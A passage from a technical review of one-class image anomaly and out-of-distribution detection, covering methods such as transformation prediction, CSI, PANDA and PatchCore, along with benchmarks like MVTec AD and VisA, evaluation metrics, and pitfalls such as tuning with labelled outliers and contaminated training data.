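| MVTec AD | 0.762 | At most 0.002 |
| VisA | 0.618 | At most 0.020 |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 0.594 | At most 0.031 |

The defence did more harm to the detector's ability to locate defects within an image. On metal parts, its score for this task on unaltered images fell from 90.5% to 84.4%. The attack worked through a second network trained to imitate the nearest-neighbour score, so attacking the score directly might do more damage.

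## Features learned from other tasks, since 2018

On CIFAR-10, one-class losses such as those of HRN and DROCC raised AUROC from Deep SVDD's 0.648 to between 0.71 and 0.75. Changing the task used to learn features produced much larger gains. Researchers first designed tasks that need only in-class images, and then used features from networks trained on large collections of other images.

### Predicting the transformation

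Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, turned the one-class problem into ordinary classification:

1. Apply 72 transformations to every in-class image. Each one combines a choice of flipping or not, one of nine shifts and one of four rotations.
2. Train a classifier with 72 outputs to name the transformation.
3. Apply all 72 transformations to a new image and see how confidently the classifier names each of them.

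The 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class become 360,000 labelled examples, and nobody has to label them by hand. A constant output gives a high loss, so collapse is no longer the best solution. With pⱼ as the probability that the classifier gives to the correct transformation Tⱼ, a simple anomaly score is

s(x) = 1 − (1/72) × Σⱼ pⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

The full method uses all 72 probabilities for each transformed image and measures how well they match the pattern typical of the class. It works only slightly better than the simple score.

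Three experiments with digits, each using only two transformations, show when the idea works:

| Class | OOD digit | Transformations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | None, or a flip | 0.957 |
| 8 | 3 | None, or a flip | 0.646 |
| 8 | 3 | None, or a shift of 7 pixels | 0.919 |

A mirrored 3 opens on the wrong side, so a network trained on threes easily learns to detect mirroring. An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the network can't distinguish the two versions, and its low confidence identifies the 8 as coming from outside the class. When 8 is the training class, the network can't solve the task even on its training images and learns little. By the same reasoning, a detector of threes might accept a capital B, whose bumps face the same way as a 3's.

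On CIFAR-10 the method averaged 0.860. It did best on cars and horses, at about 0.96, and worst on cats (0.724) and aeroplanes (0.747), perhaps because these appear at more varied angles. On larger photographs of cats and dogs it averaged 0.888, while none of the methods Golan and El-Yaniv compared it with exceeded 0.57. Blurring, sharpening and brightness changes were poor additions to the list of transformations. In 2019 Hendrycks and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 average to 0.901 with a network that predicts rotations and shifts through separate outputs.

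### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning, which COBRA also uses, starts by making two copies of each training image, with random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. If z and z⁺ are the features of the two copies, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ)]

The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including z⁺. The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

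Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the batch contains two other copies. If each of these has a similarity of 0.1, the loss is 0.34, and if each has 0.5, the loss rises to 0.64. Training therefore moves different images apart, even when both show a cat.

Although this loss spreads out the class, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) combined it with a score based on the nearest training image and obtained an average AUROC of 0.879 on CIFAR-10.

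### Rotated images as negatives

Researchers who train features for classification usually avoid rotation, because treating a rotated image as another copy of the original can make the features worse. Tack and colleagues found the same for detection, but the result reversed when they treated the rotated image as a different image. They compared six transformations in both roles:

| Transformation | AUROC for telling changed images from originals | CIFAR-10 AUROC, treated as the same image | CIFAR-10 AUROC, treated as different |
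|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffled parts | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Covered patch | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Edge filter | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

A network trained to match an upright horse with a sideways one learns to ignore orientation, but if it must tell them apart, it has to represent the normal arrangement of head, legs and ground. The rotated horse acts as an artificial negative that shares the colours and textures of the class but not its layout.

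The first column of results suggests a way to choose a transformation without OOD images. It shows how easily a detector trained with the plain contrastive loss can tell the changed images from the originals. Rotation and shuffling changed the images most by this measure and also worked best as negatives. Rotation is a bad choice for textures, because they look much the same at any angle. On photographs of textures, Tack and colleagues found that rotation made detection worse, while adding noise improved it.

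CSI rotates every image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, applies the contrastive loss to all four versions, and adds a second loss for predicting the rotation. The contrastive part alone reached 0.916 and the rotation part alone 0.886, compared with 0.943 for both. To score a new image, CSI finds the most similar training image and multiplies the similarity by the length of the new image's feature vector. It sums these products over the four rotations and adds the rotation classifier's outputs.

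CSI also did well where density models of images fail. After training on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, it detected the house numbers of SVHN with an AUROC of 0.998. Images from CIFAR-100, which look more like those in CIFAR-10, were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.892.

### Nearest neighbours among pretrained features

All these methods have to learn their features from a few thousand images. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, tried skipping that step. They passed the in-class images through a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, that others had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They stored its last features before the classification layer and scored each new image by its average distance to the nearest stored ones. This detector requires no training on the class at all, and it beat transformation prediction on every dataset they tested, including these:

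| Dataset | Training images per class | Transformation prediction | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 0.932 | 0.945 |
| Objects in aerial photographs | 649 | 0.733 | 0.930 |
| White blood cells | 59 | 0.577 | 0.874 |
| Bird species | 30 | 0.644 | 0.953 |
| Flower species | 10 | 0.659 | 0.941 |

The gap is small when the class has thousands of images and very large when it has dozens. Ten photographs are far too few to learn what distinguishes a flower species, but they are enough to locate the species in a feature space that already separates flowers.

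Reiss and colleagues also tested how much one-class training contributes to Deep SVDD's results. They took the features of its autoencoder and replaced the one-class training with whitening, a fixed linear formula that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.646, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD, so one-class training gave almost no improvement over whitening on that dataset.

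### PANDA's guards against collapse

Further training can still improve pretrained features. PANDA starts from the ImageNet network and trains only its later layers, minimising the same squared distance from a centre as Deep SVDD. It keeps the biases, since removing them would rule out most existing networks, so Reiss and colleagues tested three other ways to prevent collapse.

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to stop training early, which for CIFAR-10 means after 15 passes through the data. This works because the network improves before it collapses. However, the best stopping point varies between datasets, and finding it would require out-of-distribution images.

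The second option chooses a stopping point for each test image. PANDA saves a copy of the network every five passes. For each copy, it divides the test image's distance from the centre by the average distance of the training images, and the largest ratio becomes the anomaly score. For example, if the training average falls from 10 to 2 while the distance of an odd image falls from 12 to 8, its ratio rises from 1.2 to 4, even though the image has moved closer to the centre.

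The third option, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task:

loss = Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) × Σⱼ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ* is the pretrained value of weight j and θⱼ is its current value. The importance Fⱼ is the average squared gradient of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. Computing Fⱼ requires a sample of the original training data, but it only has to be done once.

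| Dataset | No further training | Fixed stop | Stop chosen per image | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.943 |

When training stopped at a fixed point, training on cats and dogs made results worse overall. With the weight penalty, no result here was worse than the untrained baseline, although CIFAR-100 results did not improve. The penalty only delays collapse, so the user still has to decide when to stop training.

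### The mean-shifted contrastive loss

CSI's success suggests replacing PANDA's loss with a contrastive one. Reiss and Hoshen (2021) tried this in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, and the pretrained features quickly deteriorated. The features of one class point in similar directions because the ImageNet network already groups similar images. The contrastive loss pushes them to spread over all directions, and this dominates the training. Training therefore destroys the compactness that made the features useful and does little to bring copies of the same image together.

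They fix this by measuring angles from the centre of the class instead of from the origin. They scale each list of features to length 1, subtract the average c of the training features, and apply the usual contrastive loss to the results. For example, two features in the plane at 80 and 100 degrees are 20 degrees apart when measured from the origin, with a similarity of 0.94. Measured from their average, (0, 0.985), they lie in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. The class is already spread out around its own centre, so training can focus on matching copies.

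The new loss averaged 0.972 on CIFAR-10 with the same type of ResNet as PANDA. It reached 0.986 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It still collapses after very long training, though more slowly than PANDA. It offers no advantage to a network that starts from random weights.

Part of the progress came from comparing only the directions of the features and ignoring their lengths. This raised the nearest-neighbour baseline from 0.925 to 0.958 without any training, only slightly below PANDA's 0.962. The length of an ImageNet feature mainly reflects the classifier's confidence, which Reiss and Hoshen found did not distinguish in-class images from others.

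Detectors based on rotation prediction don't benefit from pretraining. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered CSI's score from 0.943 to 0.895. Reiss and colleagues explain a similar drop with the example of deer and horses. A network trained only on deer may use the antlers to judge an image's orientation, and then fail on horses. A pretrained network can use the sky, which works for both. In their test, pretraining raised rotation-prediction accuracy on OOD images from 52% to 61%, so errors became a weaker sign that an image was unfamiliar.

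### CIFAR-10 scores since 2018

These are average AUROCs for the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10, without labelled anomalies or borrowed outliers:

| Year | Method | Source of features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep SVDD | In-class images | 0.648 |
| 2018 | Transformation prediction | In-class images | 0.860 |
| 2019 | OCGAN | In-class images | 0.657 |
| 2019 | Rotation and shift prediction | In-class images | 0.901 |
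| 2020 | HRN | In-class images | 0.713 |
| 2020 | DROCC | In-class images | 0.742 |
| 2020 | CSI | In-class images | 0.943 |
| 2020 | Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | 0.925 |
| 2020 | PANDA | ImageNet | 0.962 |
| 2021 | Mean-shifted loss, ResNet | ImageNet | 0.972 |
| 2021 | Mean-shifted loss, vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.986 |

Among the methods that use only in-class images, those that learn features by telling transformed images apart score at least 0.86, and the others score below 0.75. The choice of task therefore made more difference than the source of the images. The rows also differ in network size, since Deep SVDD used a very small network, while CSI and the pretrained methods used much larger ones.

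### Larger pretrained networks in 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors often use DINOv2, a family of networks trained without labels on very large image collections. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) keep a DINOv2 network fixed as a teacher and train two student networks to match it on normal images. One student learns to reproduce the teacher's summary of the whole image, and the other reconstructs the teacher's features patch by patch, which suits small defects. Because the students are trained only on normal images, they tend to match the teacher less closely on abnormal ones, so a larger mismatch gives a higher anomaly score.

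Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10. This figure doesn't belong in the table above because it comes from a multi-class setting, where a single detector learns several normal classes at once. This is usually harder than learning one class. When Reiss and Hoshen treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as OOD, their method scored 0.853 and plain nearest neighbours scored 0.762.

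Most of the newer comparisons use factory images, where better general features also mean better detection. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), differences in how well a single linear layer can classify ImageNet from a network's features account for 91% of the variation in detection scores (R² = 0.91). *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares networks on the task of finding defects from a few normal examples:

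| Network | Pretraining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 0.961 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.952 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 0.878 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.790 |
| Wide ResNet | ImageNet labels | 0.731 |

Good features evidently do not require captions. The same families of networks were still in use in 2026. *DuoAD* (2026) uses DINOv2, DINOv3 or MetaCLIP-2 to compare new images with a few normal ones, and requires no training. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) trains a decoder on top of a fixed DINOv2.

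Vision-language models such as CLIP make it possible to describe in words what matters. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses language to adjust the features before measuring distances. It was tested on coloured MNIST digits, where the detector should respond to the digit and ignore the colour. With a small CLIP model, the adjustment raised AUROC from 0.924 for plain nearest neighbours to 0.985, and with a larger one from 0.898 to 0.996. The larger model was worse without the adjustment, perhaps because its features respond more to colour.

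Accurate text descriptions don't always improve detection. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) replaces the correct descriptions of medical images with descriptions meant for other datasets, and the average AUROC of a simple detector changed from 0.964 to 0.963. That detector was also given some labelled anomalies, which may have left little for the text to add, so it remains unclear how much text helps when only normal images are available.

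### Whether this is still one-class learning

ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog, along with cats, frogs, ships and lorries. If a detector for CIFAR-10's cats uses features from an ImageNet classifier, those features come from a network already trained on labelled examples to tell cats from the classes that count as OOD in the test. Perera and Patel (2021), in *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, take the strict view that the problem by definition allows only data from the one class, which rules out pretrained networks.

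Reiss and colleagues reply that how well a method can perform without outside data is "of mostly pure academic interest". Pretrained networks are free to download, their training labels need not relate to the anomalies, and the same features work for blood cells and aerial photographs, which look nothing like ImageNet. They contrast pretraining with outlier exposure, which needs images that resemble the anomalies. Adding outlier exposure to PANDA raised the CIFAR-10 score to 0.989 but lowered the Fashion-MNIST score from 0.956 to 0.918.

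Direct evidence shows that overlap between pretraining and test classes inflates some scores. Li and colleagues tested 54 classifiers of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had already been trained on those other classes, and they detected the images much better than networks without that pretraining that were equally accurate on the standard classes.

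Overlap doesn't explain everything, though, since HRN reached 0.966 even without the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. Pretraining also matters less on CIFAR-10 than the table suggests. With the same small ResNet, the pretrained mean-shifted loss method scored 0.948 and CSI scored 0.943. A larger network could improve the pretrained method but didn't help CSI. When Reiss and Hoshen cut the training set to 200 images, still using the small ResNet, the mean-shifted loss scored 0.931 and CSI scored 0.813.

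A user with few examples should therefore use pretrained features, whether or not the method counts as one-class. But the score of 0.986 is weak evidence of how much a network can learn from one class, and CSI's 0.943 is a better guide. The 0.986 also poorly predicts performance on objects that the pretraining data did not cover. For those, a user may get something closer to the 0.874 that plain nearest neighbours scored on blood cells.

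### Features that do not separate OOD inputs

Li and colleagues' objection to classifier features is about detection, whatever the method is called. In the example of the unseen dogs, the network classified its three training classes with 95% accuracy but detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Pretrained ImageNet features separate cats from dogs almost perfectly, with the mean-shifted loss reaching 0.993 on larger photographs of the two. The three-class network therefore failed because it lacked the necessary features, not because dogs are inherently hard to detect.

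To measure how much information is missing from larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier given labelled features of both in-class and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and iNaturalist's plants and animals. On the harder sets, even the oracle made many mistakes. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, meaning no score computed from those features could remove it. This is slightly overstated, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better. But a detector trained without OOD images is unlikely to find such a boundary.

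A second source of error is features that carry irrelevant information. Li and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction. They used the OOD images to choose how many principal components, the main directions of variation, to keep. This selection raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images.

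Larger networks reduce both kinds of error, but slowly. With the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best practical detector scored well below the oracle.

Detecting OOD inputs by the classifier's uncertainty instead of its features causes other errors. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly uncertain about the label, and a detector flags these ordinary photographs as OOD. Uncertainty separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks.

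Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble the outside inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network detected bottles and cans as outside inputs but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Better density models can detect worse

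Li and colleagues also argue that generative models answer the wrong question, because the density of the class says nothing about where OOD inputs lie. Their example has in-class data from a standard Gaussian and OOD data from a Gaussian of the same width centred at 2. The model is another Gaussian of that width, and only its centre can move. The true centre, 0, is not the best one for detection. Adding a case with OOD data on the other side shows what the improvement costs:

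| Centre of the model | AUROC, OOD data at 2 | AUROC, OOD data at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Very far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A wrong model helps only if we know which side the OOD inputs will appear on. The example shows that density alone can't give the best detector for a particular kind of OOD input, but it doesn't show that a worse density model is better in general.

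They found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, then gradually changed its shape from the measured one to an equal spread in all directions. The likelihood of in-class images fell, while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also compared flows of different sizes trained on celebrity portraits. The flows with the lowest likelihood were bad at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point detection got worse as likelihood improved.

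A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist images by its denoising loss, but failed badly on textures. It often restored noisy textures accurately, although it had not been trained on the texture dataset. Detection by diffusion reconstruction had worked well with narrower training sets such as CIFAR-10. A model trained on all of ImageNet has learned so many surfaces and patterns that it may also restore unfamiliar textures accurately.

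Part of the trouble is that a density model describes every detail. Suppose half the training images show dogs and half show cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats evenly among ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look more anomalous than cats even though both are equally common. A detector meant to find other animals should use features that distinguish species but not breeds.

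### What applies without class labels

Information missing from the features is as much a problem for one-class detectors as for classifiers. Nearest neighbours, PANDA and the student networks can detect only differences that their features represent. Pretraining on more varied images makes the features less likely to miss a relevant difference, but in-class images can't show whether they do.

Irrelevant features also remain a problem, because a nearest-neighbour distance counts every feature, including those that don't matter for the task. Users can reduce this problem by describing the relevant property in words, as in the test on coloured digits. They need to know which property matters, but that is easier than knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

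The results on label uncertainty do not apply to detectors that measure distances, because these do not choose between classes, but they have a counterpart in transformation prediction. A network that can't tell an 8 from its mirror image is uncertain even about ordinary eights, so its confidence is a poor indicator of whether an image belongs to the class.

The experiment with cups and skyscrapers applies to any one-class method that trains on artificial negatives, including CSI. A network trained with rotated horses as negatives learns to detect an unusual layout, but that may not help it reject a donkey standing upright in a field. The results on generative models apply unchanged, because those models never used class labels.

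## How detectors are tested, from plane figures to factory images

We can judge a detector exactly only if we know where the class ends. Nobody knows the boundary for horses or handwritten threes, so researchers often begin with figures in the plane, where they choose the support themselves and can draw the accepted region on top of it.

### A ring in a box

Suppose the in-class points fill a ring between circles of radius 1 and 2, centred in a 6-by-6 box, and the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the box. The ring has an area of π × (2² − 1²) = 9.42, which leaves 26.58 outside it, including 3.14 in the hole. A detector that accepts the whole disc wrongly accepts about 12% of the OOD inputs.

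A drawing shows the mistake at once, but AUROC barely registers it. If the detector gives one score to the whole disc and a higher one to everything beyond, it ranks 88% of OOD inputs correctly and ties on the other 12%. AUROC is 0.88 + 0.12/2, or 0.94. The size of the box, which has nothing to do with the detector, changes this figure a great deal:

| Side of the box | Share of the outside area in the hole | AUROC |
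|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 12% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.996 |

Plane figures are most useful for finding faults. The training points cover the ring densely, so a shortage of data can't explain a failure. Success on a plane figure is much weaker evidence that a detector will work on images. COOL's maps of circles in the plane looked right, but its one-class networks rejected only about 60% of digits from other classes on MNIST.

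One reason is that volume behaves differently in high dimensions. In d dimensions the hole fills (1/2)ᵈ of the ball around it. With the same radii and a box with sides of length 6, a detector that accepts the whole ball gives these results:

| Dimensions | Hole as a share of the ball | Hole as a share of the outside | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.2% | 0.989 |
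| 5 | 3.1% | 0.07% | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.000004% | 1.0000 |

In the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, evenly spread outliers would almost never land in the hole, but real out-of-distribution inputs could. A plain grey image, for example, can lie in the space enclosed by the shell where most samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian fall.

The dense coverage doesn't carry over to ten dimensions either. About 940 points are enough to put one in every square of side 0.1 in the plane ring, while the ten-dimensional version needs about 26 trillion points for the same coverage.

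### One-vs-rest and dataset-pair tests

Nobody can draw the support of image data, so researchers use labelled collections to decide what counts as outside. A one-vs-rest test takes the in-class and OOD images from the same dataset. The images have the same size and come from similar sources, so they differ mainly in the type of object. A *dataset-pair test* trains on one dataset and treats a different dataset as OOD. The two datasets usually differ in their objects, but also in sharpness, noise, compression and framing.

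A detector can do very well on a dataset pair by responding only to those low-level differences. Kim and Yoon raised a flow's AUROC from near 0 to near 1 just by adding faint noise to the OOD images. The choice of pair can also decide which detector wins. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, used ordinary ImageNet photographs as the in-class data and tested two kinds of OOD image:

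| Detector | Optical illusions with animals | Astronomy images |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.9985 | 0.4977 |
| Autoencoder | 0.9472 | 0.1864 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.8830 | 0.6757 |
| RangeAD | 0.9945 | 0.9592 |

Reporting only the first column would favour the isolation forest, which is no better than guessing in the second. The autoencoder probably fails on astronomy images because dark, smooth pictures are easy to copy. RangeAD, which counts how many of a network's units give outputs outside their usual range, had the most consistent results, but it relies on a classifier already trained on ImageNet's labels. The autoencoder and Deep SVDD were trained on only a tenth of the available images, to save memory.

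One-vs-rest tests avoid most low-level differences, but colour and background can still reveal the class, as they did for CIFAR-10's deer and frogs. The correct output also depends on how the dataset divides its classes, which a detector can't infer from the training images. A detector trained on dogs of many breeds must accept all of them, but should flag wolves only if the dataset puts them in a separate class.

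A detector's score therefore depends on the test as well as the detector. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) studied this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* by building a large collection of benchmarks that varied in how hard the anomalies were to detect, how common they were, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant features the data contained. Most image benchmarks fix all four of these properties without reporting them.

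### MVTec AD and VisA

Factories need to find small defects, such as a scratch on a bottle, rather than tell bottles from other objects. The company MVTec published a dataset for this purpose, MVTec AD, in 2019. It has five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as screws and toothbrushes. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports 73 types of defect and a mask for each defective image that marks the affected pixels. All 3,629 training images show intact items. According to *MIAD* (2022), the test set has 467 normal images and 1,258 defective ones.

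Each product is a separate one-class problem, and researchers usually average the results over the 15 products. Some of the test sets are very small. The figures in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) imply that the toothbrush test has only 12 intact brushes, so one false alarm means a false-alarm rate of 8%.

VisA, from 2022, covers 12 products with more complex structures. It is about twice as large, with 9,621 normal and 1,200 defective images according to *ResAD++* (2025).

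### PatchCore and its memory of patches

A scratch may cover a thousandth of a photograph and hardly change the features of the image as a whole. The main response has been to compare small patches instead. PatchCore, introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), works as follows:

1. Pass every normal training image through a network pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Take the features of each patch from the network's middle layers and store them in a memory.
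3. Thin out the memory.
4. For a new image, find the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one.
5. Use the distances as a map of the likely defects, and the largest distance as the basis of the score for the whole image.

With φ(u) as the features of patch u and M as the memory, the patch score is

s(u) = smallest ‖φ(u) − m‖ over all m in M

This is the union-of-balls detector of 1980, applied to patches in a learned feature space. PatchCore doesn't train on the product at all.

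The thinning step keeps the search fast. If 209 photographs of bottles yield 784 patches each, the memory starts with about 164,000 entries, and keeping 1% leaves about 1,600. *IM-IAD* (2023) describes the procedure, which repeatedly adds the patch furthest from those already chosen. For example, if patches lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 9 and the procedure starts from 0, it picks 9 and then 5, which leaves every discarded patch within 0.2 of a stored one. A random choice of three patches could easily have left out the one at 5, and a normal patch there would then have looked like a defect.

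With a quarter of the patches in memory, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD, compared with 0.979 for PaDiM, an earlier patch method. It misclassified fewer than 50 images at the best threshold, but finding that threshold requires the test labels.

Comparing patches one at a time can fail to detect a missing part, because the patches that remain may all look normal. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, call such cases logical defects, because detecting them means noticing that something expected is absent.

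### Measures for individual pixels

Inspectors also want to know where the defect is. Pixel-level AUROC measures this by treating each pixel as a separate input, but the scores look very good because nearly all pixels are normal. Suppose 1,000 of a photograph's million pixels belong to a scratch, and each of them scores higher than 95% of the normal pixels. The pixel AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold low enough to flag the whole scratch also flags about 50,000 normal pixels.

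Large defects dominate pixel-level AUROC too. *AU-PRO*, the area under the per-region overlap curve, gives each defect equal weight. At each threshold, it averages the share of each defective region that the detector flags. If a detector flags all of a 900-pixel stain and none of a 100-pixel crack, it finds 90% of the defective pixels, but its average overlap is 50%. The curve plots this average against the share of normal pixels flagged. AU-PRO is the area under the curve up to a limit on that share, rescaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. The usual limit on MVTec AD is 30%, which is very generous because it lets a detector wrongly flag almost 30% of a photograph that is nearly all intact.

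The *F1 score* combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that are defective, with recall, the share of defective pixels flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the scratch example, recall is 1 and precision is about 0.02, so F1 is about 0.04. Unlike AUROC and AU-PRO, F1 requires choosing a threshold.

### Near-perfect scores and what they hide

INP-Former (Luo et al., 2025) summarises the normal content of each test image in six lists of features, called prototypes, then tries to rebuild the image's DINOv2 features from them. A defect should be hard to rebuild because the prototypes mostly describe the intact parts. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained the model in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) and obtained AUROCs of 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.989 on VisA, the same as the published results.

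Scores this high make designs hard to compare. When Liang and Osorio Rivera switched two extra loss terms on and off, all four versions with prototypes scored between 0.9960 and 0.9964 on MVTec AD, averaged over five random seeds.

Differences between detectors reappear on harder data. Baitieva and colleagues tested eight detectors on VAD, a set of 5,000 photographs of one product with more than 20 kinds of real defect. PatchCore scored 0.880, while the newer methods GLASS and SimpleNet, which do extremely well on MVTec AD, scored 0.792 and 0.697. Lab photographs have tidy backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, leaving the objects and defects unchanged. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed.

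### MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) responded to these near-perfect scores with eight harder products and more than 8,000 images. The products include transparent vials, overlapping walnuts and shiny cans, and some defects are extremely small. The training images all have the same lighting. One test set keeps that lighting, and another shows the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

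MVTec doesn't publish the labels for these two sets. Researchers upload their predictions to a server that calculates the scores, and they have a smaller labelled set for development. In the 2025 VAND 3.0 challenge, described by Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, each account could submit only twice a week, which made it harder to tune a method on the hidden images. These are the pixel-level F1 scores, in percent:

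| Method | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| ISVL, the 2025 winner | 53.81 | 51.43 |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.42 | 54.35 |

SuperADD (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) is a patch-memory detector like PatchCore, so PatchCore's very low score doesn't mean that its central idea fails. SuperADD takes its features from the newer DINOv3 network, processes each photograph in large overlapping tiles, and varies the brightness of the training images to prepare for new lighting. It also closes small gaps in the flagged areas.

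PatchCore does much better on a measure that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. On larger input images, its AU-PRO was 41.9% under the training lighting and 35.8% under mixed lighting, even with the limit on flagged normal pixels reduced to 5%. INP-Former reached 37.1% and 34.0% with its better setting, though the two methods used different image sizes. Part of PatchCore's low F1 may come from a bad threshold. The rest may come from false alarms within AU-PRO's limit, since flagging even 5% of the normal pixels can reduce F1 to almost zero.

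SuperADD's average also hides large differences between products. Under mixed lighting it scored 86% on fabric and 0.4% on cans, where thin scratches are hard even for people to see. Roming and colleagues report that it also often fails to detect when something is missing, such as the contents of a vial.

### Settings chosen with labelled outliers

Researchers often choose kernel widths, radii and stopping points with the help of labelled outliers, which a one-class user doesn't have.

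Baitieva and colleagues measured how much this can help. They trained three detectors on VAD, either for a fixed number of passes or until performance peaked on a validation set that included defective items:

| Detector | Fixed number of passes | Stopped using labelled defects |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 0.684 (160 passes) | 0.825 (12 passes) |
| CSFlow | 0.818 (240 passes) | 0.845 (65 passes) |
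| RD4AD | 0.844 (200 passes) | 0.866 (35 passes) |

SimpleNet gained 0.141, more than many papers report for a new method. The validation images were separate from the test images, so the gains are real for anyone who has labelled defects. Baitieva and colleagues found that many papers report results from a stopping point chosen on the test set itself, which can also raise scores by luck.

Thresholds raise the same problem. SuperAD, the predecessor of SuperADD, set a separate threshold for each product by maximising F1 on labelled test images. SuperADD instead sets aside an eighth of the normal training images, finds the distance below which 95% of their patches fall, and multiplies it by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5 to get the threshold. That range came from experiments, so labelled defects probably still influenced it, but one constant for eight products leaves far less room for tuning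 than eight separate thresholds.

### Contaminated training data

One-class training assumes that someone has removed the outliers. Baitieva and colleagues cite evidence that human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect, so some defective items will end up among the "normal" images. They replaced part of the training set with defective images and averaged the AUROC over 15 products:

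| Detector | Clean | 4% defective | 16% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.892 | 0.873 | 0.847 |
| RD4AD | 0.875 | 0.854 | 0.840 |
| SimpleNet | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.688 |
| InReaCh | 0.716 | 0.789 | 0.785 |

InReaCh is designed to discard suspicious patches during training. It was the only one of the four whose performance didn't decline, but it still did worse than PatchCore at every level.

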